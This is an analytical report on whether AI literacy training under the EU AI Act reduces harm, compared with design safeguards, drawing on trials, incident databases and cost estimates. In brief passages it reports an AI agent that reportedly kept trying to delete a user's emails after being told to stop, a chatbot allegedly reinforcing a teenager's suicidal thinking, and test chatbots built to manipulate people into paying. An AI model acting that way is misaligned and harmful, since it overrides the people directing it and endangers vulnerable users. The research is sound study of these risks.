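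That is a large effect for three emails, roughly twice the average effect of financial education on behaviour. But exam grades measure how much econometrics the students knew, not whether they accepted the chatbot's mistakes. A student can learn a lot from a chatbot that is occasionally wrong without noticing its errors. The emails asked students to verify answers, but Gallegos didn't measure whether they did.

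There is less evidence from workplaces. Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026), at Microsoft, ran a field experiment with 388 employees of a large retailer who all had the same AI tool. Some took training that encouraged them to treat AI as a partner in thinking, which was associated with better documents at the top end of the quality range. Others had to follow a set procedure for using AI in pairs. They produced far fewer documents, and worse ones, than people who were free to use AI as they liked.

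This experiment is closer to what Article 4 of the EU's AI Act requires of employers than the classroom studies are. It suggests that the kind of support matters, and that an employer can make things worse by prescribing how people work. But a better document may still contain as many AI errors. Microsoft also sells AI tools to offices, so independent trials would be useful.

### Resisting a persuasive chatbot

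AI can also harm people by talking them into things. Training might help consumers resist this, but Article 4 doesn't cover them. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) presents LLMimic, a 15-minute game in which people play the role of a language model being trained. They first predict the next word in a text, then imitate example answers, and finally choose between two acceptable answers based on which earns the higher reward. They also learn how models come to make things up and how models use emotion and personal details to persuade.

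The researchers randomly assigned American adults to play the game or watch a video on the history of AI, and analysed results for 274 of them. Each person then talked to one of three chatbots. One asked for a donation to a children's charity, another tried to get money by any means, and the third helped people book a hotel but promoted certain options. Players had 42 per cent lower odds of giving money or choosing a promoted option than people who watched the video.

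Among people who had watched the video, 32 per cent agreed to pay the chatbot whose goal was to get money by any means. If the game reduced the odds of paying equally in every scenario, about 22 per cent of players would have paid that chatbot. That would be a worthwhile reduction in fraud, but the overall result is only just statistically significant, and the true effect could be much smaller. The participants also knew that no real money would change hands, and the researchers tested them straight after the game.

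Players became harder to persuade in all three scenarios, including the one with the genuine charity. Similarly, some media literacy lessons make people doubt true news as well as false news. Fan and colleagues acknowledge this problem but see signs of discernment, because players who gave to the charity gave more than other donors, and players who paid the manipulative chatbot paid less than others who paid it. But these comparisons cover only the people who agreed to pay, and the money was imaginary, which makes it easier to be generous.

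### Knowing more or feeling surer

People who know more about AI seem to rely on it differently. Puppart and Aru cite research by Horowitz and Kahn in which people with more knowledge of AI were less prone to rely on it too much or too little. They also cite a study by Jacobs and colleagues of clinicians choosing treatments. Clinicians who said they were not at all familiar with machine learning were seven times as likely to choose the AI's recommendation as those who said they were extremely familiar with it. But these are correlations, and similar correlations in financial education greatly overstated the effect of teaching.

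Many courses are also judged by how much people say they have learned. In *Thinking Like a Scientist*, Zhao, Michal and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 605 American adults to an interactive tutorial on AI, a plain document with the same explanations, or no teaching. They report that the interactive tutorial improved AI literacy and people's confidence in their own understanding. On one topic, for example, average test scores rose from 53 to 67 per cent.

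However, people who had no tutorial also improved on that topic, from 46 to 58 per cent. After adjusting for starting scores, Zhao and colleagues found no significant difference between the three groups across all topics. Some scores on language models fell in every group. The tutorial may have taught people a little, but there is stronger evidence that it made them feel more knowledgeable than that it increased their knowledge. Nobody in the study had to decide whether to accept an AI's answer, so it did not test whether the tutorial changes how people make that decision.

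In two of the other studies, people's self-ratings did not predict what they did. LLMimic raised self-rated AI literacy, but people with higher ratings were not noticeably harder to persuade, so the ratings can't explain why the game worked. Pupils in the French school answered a questionnaire about AI, including whether they knew ChatGPT's limits. Their answers had almost no correlation with their scores on the science problems (0.01, where 1 would be a perfect match).

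In *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers*, Hossain (2026) surveyed 382 students at an American university and found that the way they relied on AI varied with their AI skills. But the students who used AI most thoughtfully scored lowest on the standard measures of success. Hossain attributes this to the measures, which cover what students achieve with AI, so someone who writes most of an essay unaided gets a low score. Students reported their own skills and outcomes, so the survey can't show whether AI literacy improved their writing.

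It is still unclear whether training makes people better judges of their own work. The most direct evidence comes from the Estonian pupils, because they rated their confidence after every puzzle. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average confidence was 3.6 with the lesson and 3.7 without it, so both groups leaned towards thinking they were right, although 57 per cent of the two groups' combined answers were wrong.

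This matters to employers who ask staff to rate their own AI skills and then train only those with low ratings. If the French school had used its questionnaire to choose pupils for extra help with the science problems, choosing them at random would have worked about as well.

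## How much AI harm could a training duty prevent?

On rough assumptions, a duty to train staff would prevent 1 to 14 per cent of the harm that AI causes in their organisations' work. It would prevent a smaller share of all AI harm, because much of that harm is caused by criminals or falls on people whom no employer trains. A cheap course may still be worthwhile if organisations don't treat it as a substitute for stronger safeguards.

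### Who could have stopped it

Some errors are easy for a trained person to catch. In April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, one of America's most prestigious law firms, filed an emergency bankruptcy motion with citations that AI had invented. Anyone who looked them up would have noticed, and lawyers at another firm did. *AI Hallucinations in Filing by a Top Law Firm* (2026), a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, reprints the responsible partner's apology to the court. The firm's lawyers must complete two training modules before they can use generative AI, and the firm checks that they have. The modules warn repeatedly about invented cases and tell lawyers to "trust nothing and verify everything". The firm's separate review of citations also missed the errors. One failure doesn't show that the training is useless, because nobody knows how many false citations the firm's lawyers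 have caught.

Other errors stay hidden unless someone does the work again. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, lists an October 2025 report by the consultancy KPMG that allegedly contained invented citations and inaccurate case studies. A reviewer can look up a citation in a minute, but if a case study misdescribes what a real company did, the reviewer has to check the company's records or call someone who works there. Training can make the reviewer suspicious, but it doesn't give them the extra hours to check, and with enough of these checks the AI no longer saves any time.

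Harm can also fall on people who never see the system. In a case that Atherton dates to January 2026, Eightfold's hiring tools allegedly scored job applicants for employers in secret. Applicants who don't know about a score can't challenge it, however much they know about AI. Training the recruiter helps only a little, because bias usually shows up across hundreds of applicants and the recruiter sees one plausible score at a time. Police facial recognition has the same problem. British government tests reportedly found significantly more false matches for Black and Asian people than for white people, according to a December 2025 entry in the AI Incident Database. An officer can learn to treat a match as a lead and not as proof, but someone has to test the system on many faces to find the bias.

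Teaching might help some consumers, but Article 4 of the EU's AI Act doesn't require anyone to provide it. In May 2026, scammers reportedly cloned the voice of a California woman's daughter and used it in a fake kidnapping call. A parent who has heard of this trick might hang up and ring the child. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* reports that the FBI received 22,364 complaints involving AI in 2025, with losses of nearly $893 million. Calls from a supposed relative in trouble made up only a little over $5 million of reported losses, according to SecureWorld's *AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025*. A single romance scam allegedly used voice-cloning software to take far more, at least $28 million from more than 20,000 people. Taipei prosecutors indicted 57 people over it in September 2026.

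Relying on AI literacy training to protect a user in acute distress would be unreasonable. According to the AI Incident Database's *Chatbot developers* page, which dates the case to April 2026, the parents of a 15-year-old boy in Lebanon allege that ChatGPT reinforced his suicidal thinking before his death and failed to intervene when he expressed intent. Their complaint, like the lawsuits other families have brought over chatbots, is about how the product behaved.

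Finally, some people set out to do harm. In July 2026 a ransomware operator known as JADEPUFFER reportedly used a language model to attack a company's live database (ransomware locks up data until the victim pays). More AI literacy would only make such an attacker more effective. Victims' staff can learn to spot some attacks, but the phishing trials suggest this won't stop many. For one kind of misuse, EU lawmakers regulated the product instead. The amendment that softened Article 4 also added a ban on AI systems for making sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. In Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, the ban also covers systems that could foreseeably be used this way, unless they have reasonable safeguards.

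These groups overlap, since voice-clone fraud is both deliberate misuse and a harm to consumers. But a staff course directly targets only the first group, the errors that a trained operator can catch.

### How large is the first group?

The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to classify reports from the AI Incident Database. It attributes 35 per cent of all incidents, and 57 per cent of incidents reported in 2025, to malicious actors. Most of the malicious cases involve fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. The share of incidents from incapable or unreliable AI has fallen every year since 2021. The harms that staff training targets therefore seem to be a shrinking share of the total, at least among reported incidents.

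Ibrahim and colleagues provide a more direct figure. They used three language models to label 1,339 incidents in the same database, and all three labelled 147 of them (11 per cent) as cases of over-reliance. The labels are only moderately reliable. When one of the researchers checked 100 incidents by hand, the researcher's labels matched the models' in 78. The share is similar in Atherton's own grouping, where 19 of 148 incidents added between May and July 2026 (13 per cent) involved errors in court filings, policy documents, journalism and other formal records. Checking would often have helped in these cases.

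Atherton warns against reading such counts as frequencies. The batch contains a cluster of political videos from Kosovo largely because Atherton searched for them. The counts also give equal weight to a death and to a graduation ceremony at which an AI system skipped people's names. Weighting incidents by severity would help if people agreed on severity, but the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports only "fair" agreement between two expert reviewers in a test of ten incidents.

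The largest gap is probably ordinary mistakes that never make the news, such as a wrong figure in a sales report. Training might prevent these mistakes, so 11 per cent could be much too low for a typical office.

Even errors that are easy to check are often made by people with no employer to train them. Mukunda (2026), in *Sullivan & Cromwell Legal Snafu Shreds AI's Hype*, reports that a database of court filings with AI-invented material grew from around 90 entries to 1,333 in a year. Many came from small firms or from people representing themselves, and Article 4 would not help the latter.

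### A rough estimate

The chain from legal duty to prevented harm can be shortened to four factors:

share of harm prevented = share a trained user could avert × share of staff who complete the training × cut in errors among those who do × share of that effect that lasts

The table works through a low case and a high case for harm from AI that an organisation's own staff use.

| Factor | Low case | High case |
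|---|---|---|
| Harm a trained user could avert | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Staff who complete the training | 0.24 | 0.9 |
| Cut in errors among them | 0.19 | 0.4 |
| Share of the effect that lasts | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| **Harm prevented** | **1.1%** | **14.4%** |

Only the 0.24 and the 0.19 come from a study, the phishing trial at UC San Diego Health. The other numbers are guesses, chosen to be pessimistic in one column and optimistic in the other. Neither measured figure suits this estimate well. The 0.24 comes from lessons that people were free to close. The 0.19 is a reduction in the odds of clicking, which means about 17 per cent fewer clicks, and some of it may be due to differences between people who finished the lessons and people who didn't.

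Another figure from the same trial avoids both problems. Among everyone assigned a lesson, whether or not they finished it, the lessons prevented about one click in eight. Replacing the two middle factors with 0.125 gives 0.5 × 0.125 × 0.5, or about 3 per cent. If the eight-month average already includes any fading, the last factor isn't needed and the answer is about 6 per cent. That is probably a better central guess than either column, though it still assumes that AI training works as well as phishing training.

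Completion makes the most difference of the three factors an employer can influence. Starting from the low case, raising completion to 0.9 lifts the result from 1.1 to 4.3 per cent. Raising only the cut in errors, to 0.4, gives 2.4 per cent, and raising only the share that lasts gives 1.8 per cent. The gain from forcing everyone to finish may be smaller than this because the factors aren't independent, and people who finish only under orders may learn less. The financial technology firm that made sure its staff completed their phishing course found no clear benefit.

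The first factor, the share of harm that is avertable, may matter even more. If that share is only 11 per cent, as the count of over-reliance in the incident database suggests, the low case falls to about 0.3 per cent and the high case to about 3 per cent. A better course can't change this factor much. Even if every employee took a perfect course and remembered all of it, the duty would prevent at most half of the harm under the earlier assumption, and about a ninth under the 11 per cent assumption.

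The estimate also leaves out two effects, one that would lower it and one that would raise it. A course can do harm by making people reject correct answers, as the Estonian trial suggests. A training duty may also change what organisations do. An employer who has to explain a tool's weaknesses to 500 people might decide not to buy it, much as lenders in Chicago left rather than face the counsellors.

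### Is AI training likely to do better or worse than other training?

AI courses go out of date quickly. What pupils learn about compound interest still holds in their thirties, but a lesson built on last year's chatbot errors may teach staff to look for mistakes that their tool no longer makes and leave out new ones. *Agentic Literacy Debt* (2026) argues that people need different skills now that AI can carry out decisions as well as write text. Training may not prevent every error with these systems. In February 2026, an AI agent reportedly tried to delete the emails of Summer Yue, although she had told it to stop. Yue is a director at Meta of AI alignment, the work of getting AI to do what people intend, so a lack of AI literacy is unlikely to have been the problem.

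AI errors are also becoming harder to notice. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that language models state invented facts in the same fluent, confident style as true ones, and that errors get harder to detect as the rest of the output becomes more convincing. Fewer errors mean less harm overall, but they also give reviewers less practice at catching them. A reviewer who has found nothing wrong in 500 summaries will probably read the next one faster, and may get as little feedback on missed errors as drivers get on bad habits.

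There are also reasons to think AI training could work. Many employees use AI every day, so they can apply a lesson straight away. Employers can let staff practise on the tool they use at work, with real documents and known errors. Unlike phishing emails, AI errors aren't designed to fool anyone.

Employers also have better incentives than many consumer finance companies. A lender can profit when a borrower misunderstands a loan, but an employer usually loses money when its staff act on wrong answers, so it has some reason to want a course that works. This incentive is weaker when the mistakes harm someone else. For example, when Commonwealth Bank's staff gave out the wrong phone number, a game studio in Tasmania got the calls.

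Daily use is the strongest of these advantages, but only if people find out when they are wrong. A clerk who approves summaries all day without this feedback gets little practice at spotting errors. An employer could provide it by planting errors in the queue and showing staff afterwards which ones they missed. Until someone tests that approach over several months, there is little reason to expect an ordinary AI course to work better than an ordinary phishing course.

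### The case for a duty with a small effect

Training can cost little per person and still be expensive for each harm it prevents. Suppose an employer with 10,000 staff has 100 serious AI harms a year and gives everyone one hour of training. If an hour of work costs €40, the training costs €400,000. In the high case it prevents about 14 harms, at €28,000 each, and in the low case about one, at €350,000. A hospital could easily justify €28,000 per harm, but €350,000 would be hard to justify almost anywhere. It would make more sense to spend the hours on staff whose mistakes do the most damage.

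A stronger argument is that other safeguards need trained people. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) calls literacy the "connective tissue" of AI governance, and argues that regular, practice-oriented training keeps human oversight from becoming symbolic. It offers no trial as evidence, but the logic is reasonable. A warning that the AI has low confidence in an answer won't help a clerk who doesn't know how to respond. If training helps mainly by making other safeguards work, trials of training alone will underestimate its benefit. The EU's data protection authorities, the EDPB and EDPS, similarly recommended that any new duty on governments to promote literacy should complement, not replace, the duty on organisations that build and use AI.

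Training may also help workers object. An employee who has to approve 200 AI summaries a day can make a better case to a manager or union if they can explain what kinds of errors they are likely to miss at that speed. Lund and Teel (2026), in *An Exercise in Power-Knowledge*, want literacy teaching to go much further. They argue that most of it turns people into careful consumers of AI, when it should prepare them to question how AI systems produce knowledge and to take part in governing them.

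Lund and Teel examined four literacy frameworks and found little in any of them about the politics of training data or taking part in governance. They attribute such gaps to the interests of the institutions that write the curricula, which they say are typically the ones that create AI. Their examples don't support this, because the four frameworks come from the US labour department, Penn State University, UNESCO, and the European Commission with the OECD. The gap matters more than the motive, because Article 4 would allow a course that teaches staff to check outputs but never mentions how to contest the decision to use the tool.

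Fair access to AI's benefits is another reason to train people. Lund and Teel describe AI as a multiplier that most helps people who already have education, technical skill and money for the better models. Workplace training could narrow the gap by reaching staff who would never pay for a course, though it would not reach people without a job. The gains can be large. At the Chilean university, for example, advice by email raised exam results. However, this is an argument for spreading benefits rather than preventing harm, and a government that accepts it should judge the duty by whether less-educated workers gain.

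### False assurance and shifted blame

A completed course can make an organisation feel safer than it is. Sullivan & Cromwell, which advises OpenAI on the "safe and ethical deployment" of AI, told the court that its policies and training were safeguards "designed to prevent exactly this situation". Somebody at such a firm could easily see a list of verified completions and conclude that nobody needs to check the citations again. No study has measured how often this happens with AI. If training prevents 3 per cent of harm but leads managers to drop a check that prevented 10 per cent, total harm rises.

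Training also affects who gets the blame. Willis objects that financial education lets governments hold people responsible for dangerous products, and there is a close parallel in the AI Act. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) analyse Article 14, which will require providers of high-risk systems to enable the people overseeing them to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to defer to machines. But awareness is a weak remedy, because this tendency depends partly on how the system presents its answers, how employers organise the job, and people's workload and motivation. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that the Act doesn't deal adequately with design and context, and they question whether it should regulate the risk of automation bias directly instead of requiring awareness of it.

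The awareness rule is also hard to enforce. To prove that an overseer deferred too much, someone has to know what the right decision would have been, and often nobody does. Proving that the overseer received a warning is much easier. After a bad decision, a record of that warning could help the provider and the employer more than the person who was harmed.

Ibrahim and colleagues support user education but expect it to bring diminishing returns when the systems themselves encourage over-reliance. *Agentic Literacy Debt* goes further and treats default settings as a form of teaching, whether or not engineers intend them that way. If an agent asks for blanket permission, its users get no practice at deciding what it should be allowed to do.

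None of these authors argues that organisations should stop training people, and a law can require both training and safer design. The AI Act will eventually require both for high-risk systems, but its design duties for those systems haven't started yet, while the training duty in Article 4 already applies. Until they start, training staff without changing the tool is an obvious way for an organisation to look responsible.

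An organisation's response to a failure is a good test of whether it is shifting the blame. At Sullivan & Cromwell, the partner took responsibility, although one legal commentator assumed that a junior lawyer had made the mistake and might already have lost their job. The firm told the court it was considering improvements to its training and its review process. Its lawyers are already told to verify everything, so the review process looks like the better place to start.

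## Which design measures work where teaching fails?

A design measure reduces harm by changing a product, its default settings or a task, without relying on what the user knows. Such measures have worked better than teaching for poisonings, credit card fees and stolen passwords, but their record is more modest for pensions and misinformation. Harm from AI is harder to reduce this way because most of the changes researchers have tested still need someone to judge the AI's answer. Several made people agree with the AI more often without making them better at spotting its errors.

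### Remove the hazard first

Safety engineers rank protective measures by how effective they generally are. *Hierarchy of Controls*, from NIOSH, the US government's institute for workplace safety research, lists five levels. An employer should first try to eliminate the hazard, then to substitute something safer, then to add engineering controls such as a guard over a blade. Administrative controls, which include training, come fourth, and protective equipment comes last.

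The lower levels require more of people. The guard stays in place even if a worker forgets a safety lesson at the end of a long shift. But the higher levels can be hard to add later. An archived NIOSH page, *HIERARCHY OF CONTROLS*, notes that removing a hazard may be cheap while a process is still being designed but may require major changes once it is running.

For a law firm that wants to keep invented cases out of its filings, the first four levels might look like this:

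| Level | Measure |
|---|---|
| Elimination | Lawyers don't use AI to find cases |
| Substitution | They use a tool that can return only cases from a legal database |
| Engineering control | Software looks up every citation and blocks the filing if one doesn't exist |
| Administrative control | A course, a policy or a second lawyer who checks |

Sullivan & Cromwell's policies, training modules and citation review all belong in the bottom row. The software in the third row would have caught the cases Hall's AI invented in Alabama, including the two in his apology, but it might have missed the false quotations from real cases.

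### Pensions and credit cards

Financial education relies on people acting on what they learn, whereas automatic enrolment puts part of each salary into a pension unless the employee opts out. In *The Power of Suggestion*, Madrian and Shea (2001) studied a large American company that introduced automatic enrolment for new staff. Of the staff who joined after the change, 86 per cent took part, compared with 49 per cent of earlier joiners at a similar stage of employment. That is 37 extra savers per 100 people, while a financial course with the average effect would produce about five.

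Danish records help explain the difference. In *Active vs. Passive Decisions and Crowd-Out in Retirement Savings Accounts*, Chetty, Friedman and colleagues (2014) compared tax subsidies for saving with automatic contributions from employers. They estimated that about 85 per cent of people were passive savers, who ignored the subsidies but ended up with more savings when their employer paid in more. Each dollar the government spent on subsidies raised total saving by only about one cent. Like a subsidy, a course helps only the people who act on it.

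The lasting gain from automatic enrolment is much smaller than the jump in participation suggests. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, studied nine American pension plans and allowed for the many people who change jobs and cash in their savings. In the long run, automatic enrolment raised saving by 0.6 per cent of income, or $300 a year for someone earning $50,000. Automatic yearly increases in contributions added only another 0.3 per cent, partly because many people opted out of them. This doesn't show that courses do better, because trials of courses rarely last long enough to count the savings people later withdraw.

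The American CARD Act of 2009 allows a more direct comparison, because the same law limited credit card fees and required lenders to give customers new information. Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues (2015), in *Regulating Consumer Financial Products*, compared consumer cards with small business cards, which the law didn't cover. The fee limits cut borrowing costs by 1.6 per cent of the balance a year, or $80 for someone who owes $5,000. People with low credit scores saved more than three times as much. The researchers found no sign that lenders made up the loss through higher interest or less lending, although Willis's argument about nimble companies might lead one to expect it.

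The new information on bills had much less effect. Bills now had to show how much interest a customer would save by paying off the debt in three years instead of making minimum payments. The share of customers who paid the three-year amount rose by about half a percentage point, and total payments didn't detectably change.

### Licences, medicine bottles and hot taps

Some school driving courses lead teenagers to start driving sooner. Graduated licences instead make new drivers start under supervision, then drive alone with limits on night trips and young passengers, before they get a full licence. Russell, Vandermeer and Hartling (2011) reviewed these schemes for Cochrane and found that crashes per head among 16-year-olds typically fell by about 15 per cent in the first year.

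Some of those crashes may only have moved to a later age. Masten, Foss and Marshall (2011) found that American states with the strictest schemes had a 26 per cent lower rate of fatal crashes among drivers aged 16, but a 12 per cent higher rate among those aged 18. One explanation is that teenagers who wait until 18 for a licence skip the restrictions and have less practice. Counting only 16-year-olds would therefore overestimate the benefit.

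The case for child-resistant packaging is clearer. Rodgers (1996) estimated that it cut deaths from swallowing prescription drugs among American children under five by 45 per cent from the level earlier trends predicted, or about 460 fewer deaths between 1974 and 1992. The estimate doesn't come from a randomised trial. The packaging works whether or not parents have read about the risk of poisoning.

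Water can cause a deep burn in about five seconds at 60°C but takes several minutes at 49°C, long enough for most people to pull away. Kendrick, Stewart and colleagues (2011) randomly chose some Glasgow families with young children to have a valve fitted that limits the temperature of the bath tap. Their water came out at a median of 45°C, compared with 56°C in the other homes. The trial, with 124 families, was too small to show fewer scalds, but the link between temperature and burns is so well understood that the lower temperature is good evidence of a lower risk. Few design measures for AI have such a dependable link between what researchers can measure and the harm.

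### Sharing and signing in

Some websites have changed what users see when they share news. An accuracy prompt asks users to consider whether a headline is true, often by having them rate one. Pennycook and Rand (2022) combined 20 experiments with 26,863 people and found that these prompts reduced intentions to share false headlines by about 10 per cent. The prompts are cheap, but they still depend on the reader's judgement, and what people say they would share may differ from what they do share.

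A limit on sharing doesn't require readers to judge whether a message is true. In April 2020 WhatsApp stopped users from passing on a much-forwarded message to more than one chat at a time, and soon reported that the spread of such messages had fallen by 70 per cent. The limit presumably held back true messages as well, so it didn't improve discernment. It may still have prevented harm in places where rumours had led to beatings.

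On X, users write notes to correct misleading posts, and the site displays a note once people who usually disagree have rated it helpful. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) estimated that a note cuts later reposts by 46 per cent. Over a post's whole life, the reduction was only about 12 per cent, because most reposts came before the note appeared.

Design measures have succeeded more completely against phishing. A security key or passkey checks a website's address before signing in, which makes it almost impossible to sign in to a fake site, however convincing it looks. Google reported in 2019 that codes sent by text message had stopped 76 per cent of targeted attacks on accounts, while none of the users who relied only on security keys fell victim. The lessons at UC San Diego Health, by comparison, prevented about one click in eight. Employers still need other protection, because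 a security key doesn't stop anyone from opening an infected attachment.

### Answering before the AI does

Cognitive forcing makes people think about a question before they accept the AI's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three versions on 199 people who were choosing ingredients to make meals lower in carbohydrates. Some had to answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. They accepted wrong suggestions less often than people who got a suggestion and an explanation straight away. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, and those who enjoy hard thinking gained more than others.

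Doctors may also need this protection. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an August 2026 study in which nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, diagnosed skin conditions with an AI tool. People deferred to the AI more when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view. Physicians did too, especially when the suggestion came with an explanation.

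But another trial found no overall benefit from answering first. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 American clinicians a version of GPT-4 built to work through diagnoses with them. Clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85 per cent on written cases. Those who answered first and then revised scored 82 per cent, up from 75 per cent before they saw the AI. The difference between the groups could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, though, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher, a difference less likely to be due to chance.

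The two results are compatible, because deferring to the AI helps when it is usually right. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI working alone scored 87 per cent, and nobody planted errors in its advice. If the AI had been wrong more often, the order in which clinicians answered and consulted it might have had the opposite effect. When clinicians answered first and then consulted the AI, their scores for diagnosis and next steps fell in 8 per cent of cases and rose in 36 per cent.

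Having the clinician answer first also had a side effect, because the AI could then see the clinician's answer. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the clinician's first diagnoses 48 per cent of the time when the AI had already read them, but only 3 per cent when the AI went first. The AI was supposed to analyse each case independently, but it seems to have partly repeated the clinician's diagnoses. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion should hide the clinician's answer until the AI has finished.

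### Explanations persuade people of wrong answers too

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* tested whether people judge AI advice better when they can see more of the reasoning behind it. In the study, 240 people in Germany and Austria decided whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI that judged 75 per cent of the cars correctly. Some participants saw only the AI's overall verdict, while others also saw its separate conclusions from the photographs and the technical details. Half of each group also got written explanations.

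| What participants saw | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 69.8% | 58.1% | 11.7 points |
| Separate verdicts as well | 74.7% | 64.2% | 10.5 points |
| No written explanation | 69.9% | 60.0% | 9.9 points |
| Written explanation | 74.6% | 62.3% | 12.3 points |

Both additions made people accept more correct advice. The separate verdicts also made them accept more wrong advice, and neither addition clearly changed the gap between the two. When the photographs and the technical details agreed, people took this as confirmation, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was no more accurate in those cases. People didn't become more careful when the two conflicted.

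The Estonian lesson made pupils less willing to accept the AI's answers and this richer display made people more trusting, but neither clearly helped them tell the AI's correct answers from its wrong ones. With the display, trusting the AI more was still an improvement. People made the correct decision 66.9 per cent of the time with both additions, up from 61.8 per cent with neither, but they would have scored 75 per cent by accepting every verdict.

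For every 1,000 cars, the separate verdicts would lead people to accept about 37 more right answers and 15 more wrong ones. They would therefore do more harm than good if accepting a wrong answer is more than about 2.4 times as harmful as rejecting a right one, which could easily be the case in a hospital.

Other experiments show the same tendency. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 95 people to judge whether tutors had praised pupils effectively. When GPT-4's verdict was wrong, trained tutors made the same mistake 66 per cent of the time if they saw only the verdict and 75 per cent if they also saw written reasoning. Without any AI, they were wrong on such items about half the time, so the questions were hard. The reasoning did not significantly improve accuracy, and it added about four or five seconds to the usual six or seven that people spent on each answer.

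In the skin study that Columbia DBMI describes, explanations improved laypeople's accuracy by about 13 per cent when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21 per cent when the AI was wrong. If those are percentage points, explanations improve laypeople's average accuracy only when the AI is right more than about 62 per cent of the time. Experienced physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong, since they could compare the explanation with what they already knew. Medical students deferred more to the wrong advice. An employer might therefore show explanations to specialists and be cautious about showing them to everyone else.

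### Showing sources, doubt or nothing at all

Evidence is more useful than an explanation when people can check it quickly. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people an AI fact-checker, with the documents it had used one click away on the same screen. Participants overwhelmingly rated these documents the most useful information, whether the AI was right or wrong. They opened the documents less often when the AI also gave an explanation, so a fluent explanation can discourage checking.

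Links to outside websites are a weaker version of this. Warren and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people relied less on wrong answers when the AI listed sources, but opened at least one source only 22 to 28 per cent of the time. A hospital could avoid the extra click by displaying the sentence in the letter that supports each diagnosis. For the healthy man with tonsillitis, the software would have had no sentence about diabetes to display.

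Another measure is to display how confident the AI is, as with the accuracy cues that raised Pakistani doctors' scores by 7.6 points. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) went further and adapted the display to the user. Participants rated their trust in a simulated AI after each of 30 problems. Doctors who had first disagreed with the AI switched to its wrong diagnosis 26 per cent of the time when their trust was high, compared with 8 per cent when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68 per cent of its right diagnoses, compared with 40 per cent when it was higher.

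The researchers then gave people reasons to doubt the AI when their trust was high and reasons to believe it when their trust was low. This reduced the two kinds of mistake by up to 38 per cent. Forced pauses also reduced over-reliance, though not under-reliance. These results are some of the most encouraging for AI because the display countered whichever error the person was about to make. But the experiment was very different from ordinary office work. Each group had only 20 doctors, and everyone learned the right answer after each problem. Srinivasan and Thomason also couldn't reliably infer people's trust from their behaviour, so a real tool would have to keep asking users how much they trusted it.

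The AI can also withhold advice when it is likely to be wrong. This eliminates some errors, which puts it near the top of the hierarchy, provided the AI can identify those cases. It may also change how people treat the advice they do get. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, analysed data from 455 people who each made eight financial decisions. For about half of them, the AI withheld its advice on two decisions. Among people who rated themselves as skilled with money, this raised acceptance of the AI's later advice from 38.2 to 53.3 per cent. Among the rest, acceptance fell from 73.4 to 68.1 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

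Withholding some suggestions might therefore make experts who tire of constant advice more willing to accept it. But Wolczynski and colleagues chose at random when to withhold advice, and all the advice was correct. The experiment didn't test whether people catch more errors, and if the advice had been wrong, experts' greater acceptance of it would have been harmful.

Most of these measures rank low in the hierarchy of controls. A better display still leaves the decision to a person who may be tired or in a hurry, like the distracted reviewer at the English medical practice. Software that blocked staff from saving a diagnosis that wasn't in the original letter would probably have helped more in that case than any explanation.

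### Warnings and labels

A label is part of the product, but it works only if someone reads it and knows what to do next. The law professors Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2014) argue in *More Than You Wanted to Know* that laws requiring companies to disclose information almost always fail. Lawmakers like these laws because they seem cheap and leave people free to choose. But the more disclosures people receive, the less attention they can give each one, and many can't use the information even if they read it. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) found that only one or two in every 1,000 online software shoppers opened the licence agreement.

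Their argument is too broad when applied to very simple labels. Calorie counts on menus change what people order, though only by about 11 calories a meal. Labels on AI content are simple too, but their main problem is that they indicate how the content was made rather than whether it is accurate. Altay and Gilardi (2024) showed headlines to 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. An "AI-generated" label made people rate a headline as less accurate whether it was true or false, and whether a person or an AI had written it. Some media literacy lessons also make people more doubtful of true and false information alike.

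Labels may not protect people from persuasion either. Gallegos and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument about a public policy and told some that an AI had written it. The arguments moved people's views by nearly 10 percentage points on average, and the label made no clear difference, even though most people believed it. This doesn't necessarily mean the label failed, because an AI-written argument can be sound.

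A label helps most when content deceives people about where it came from, as with a cloned voice or a faked video of a politician. But the people who make such content have a strong incentive to leave the label off.

### What the AI Act requires of designers

The EU's AI Act contains a version of the hierarchy of controls. Article 9, as shown in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, requires providers of high-risk systems first to reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then to add controls for the risks they can't eliminate, and third to give deployers information and, where appropriate, training.

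Article 14 applies this to human oversight by requiring providers to build high-risk systems so that people can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, override it and stop the system safely. More concretely, if a system identifies someone from biometric data such as their face, the deployer can't act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. Two reviewers who look at the same misleading match may also make the same mistake, so the second adds less protection than it seems to.

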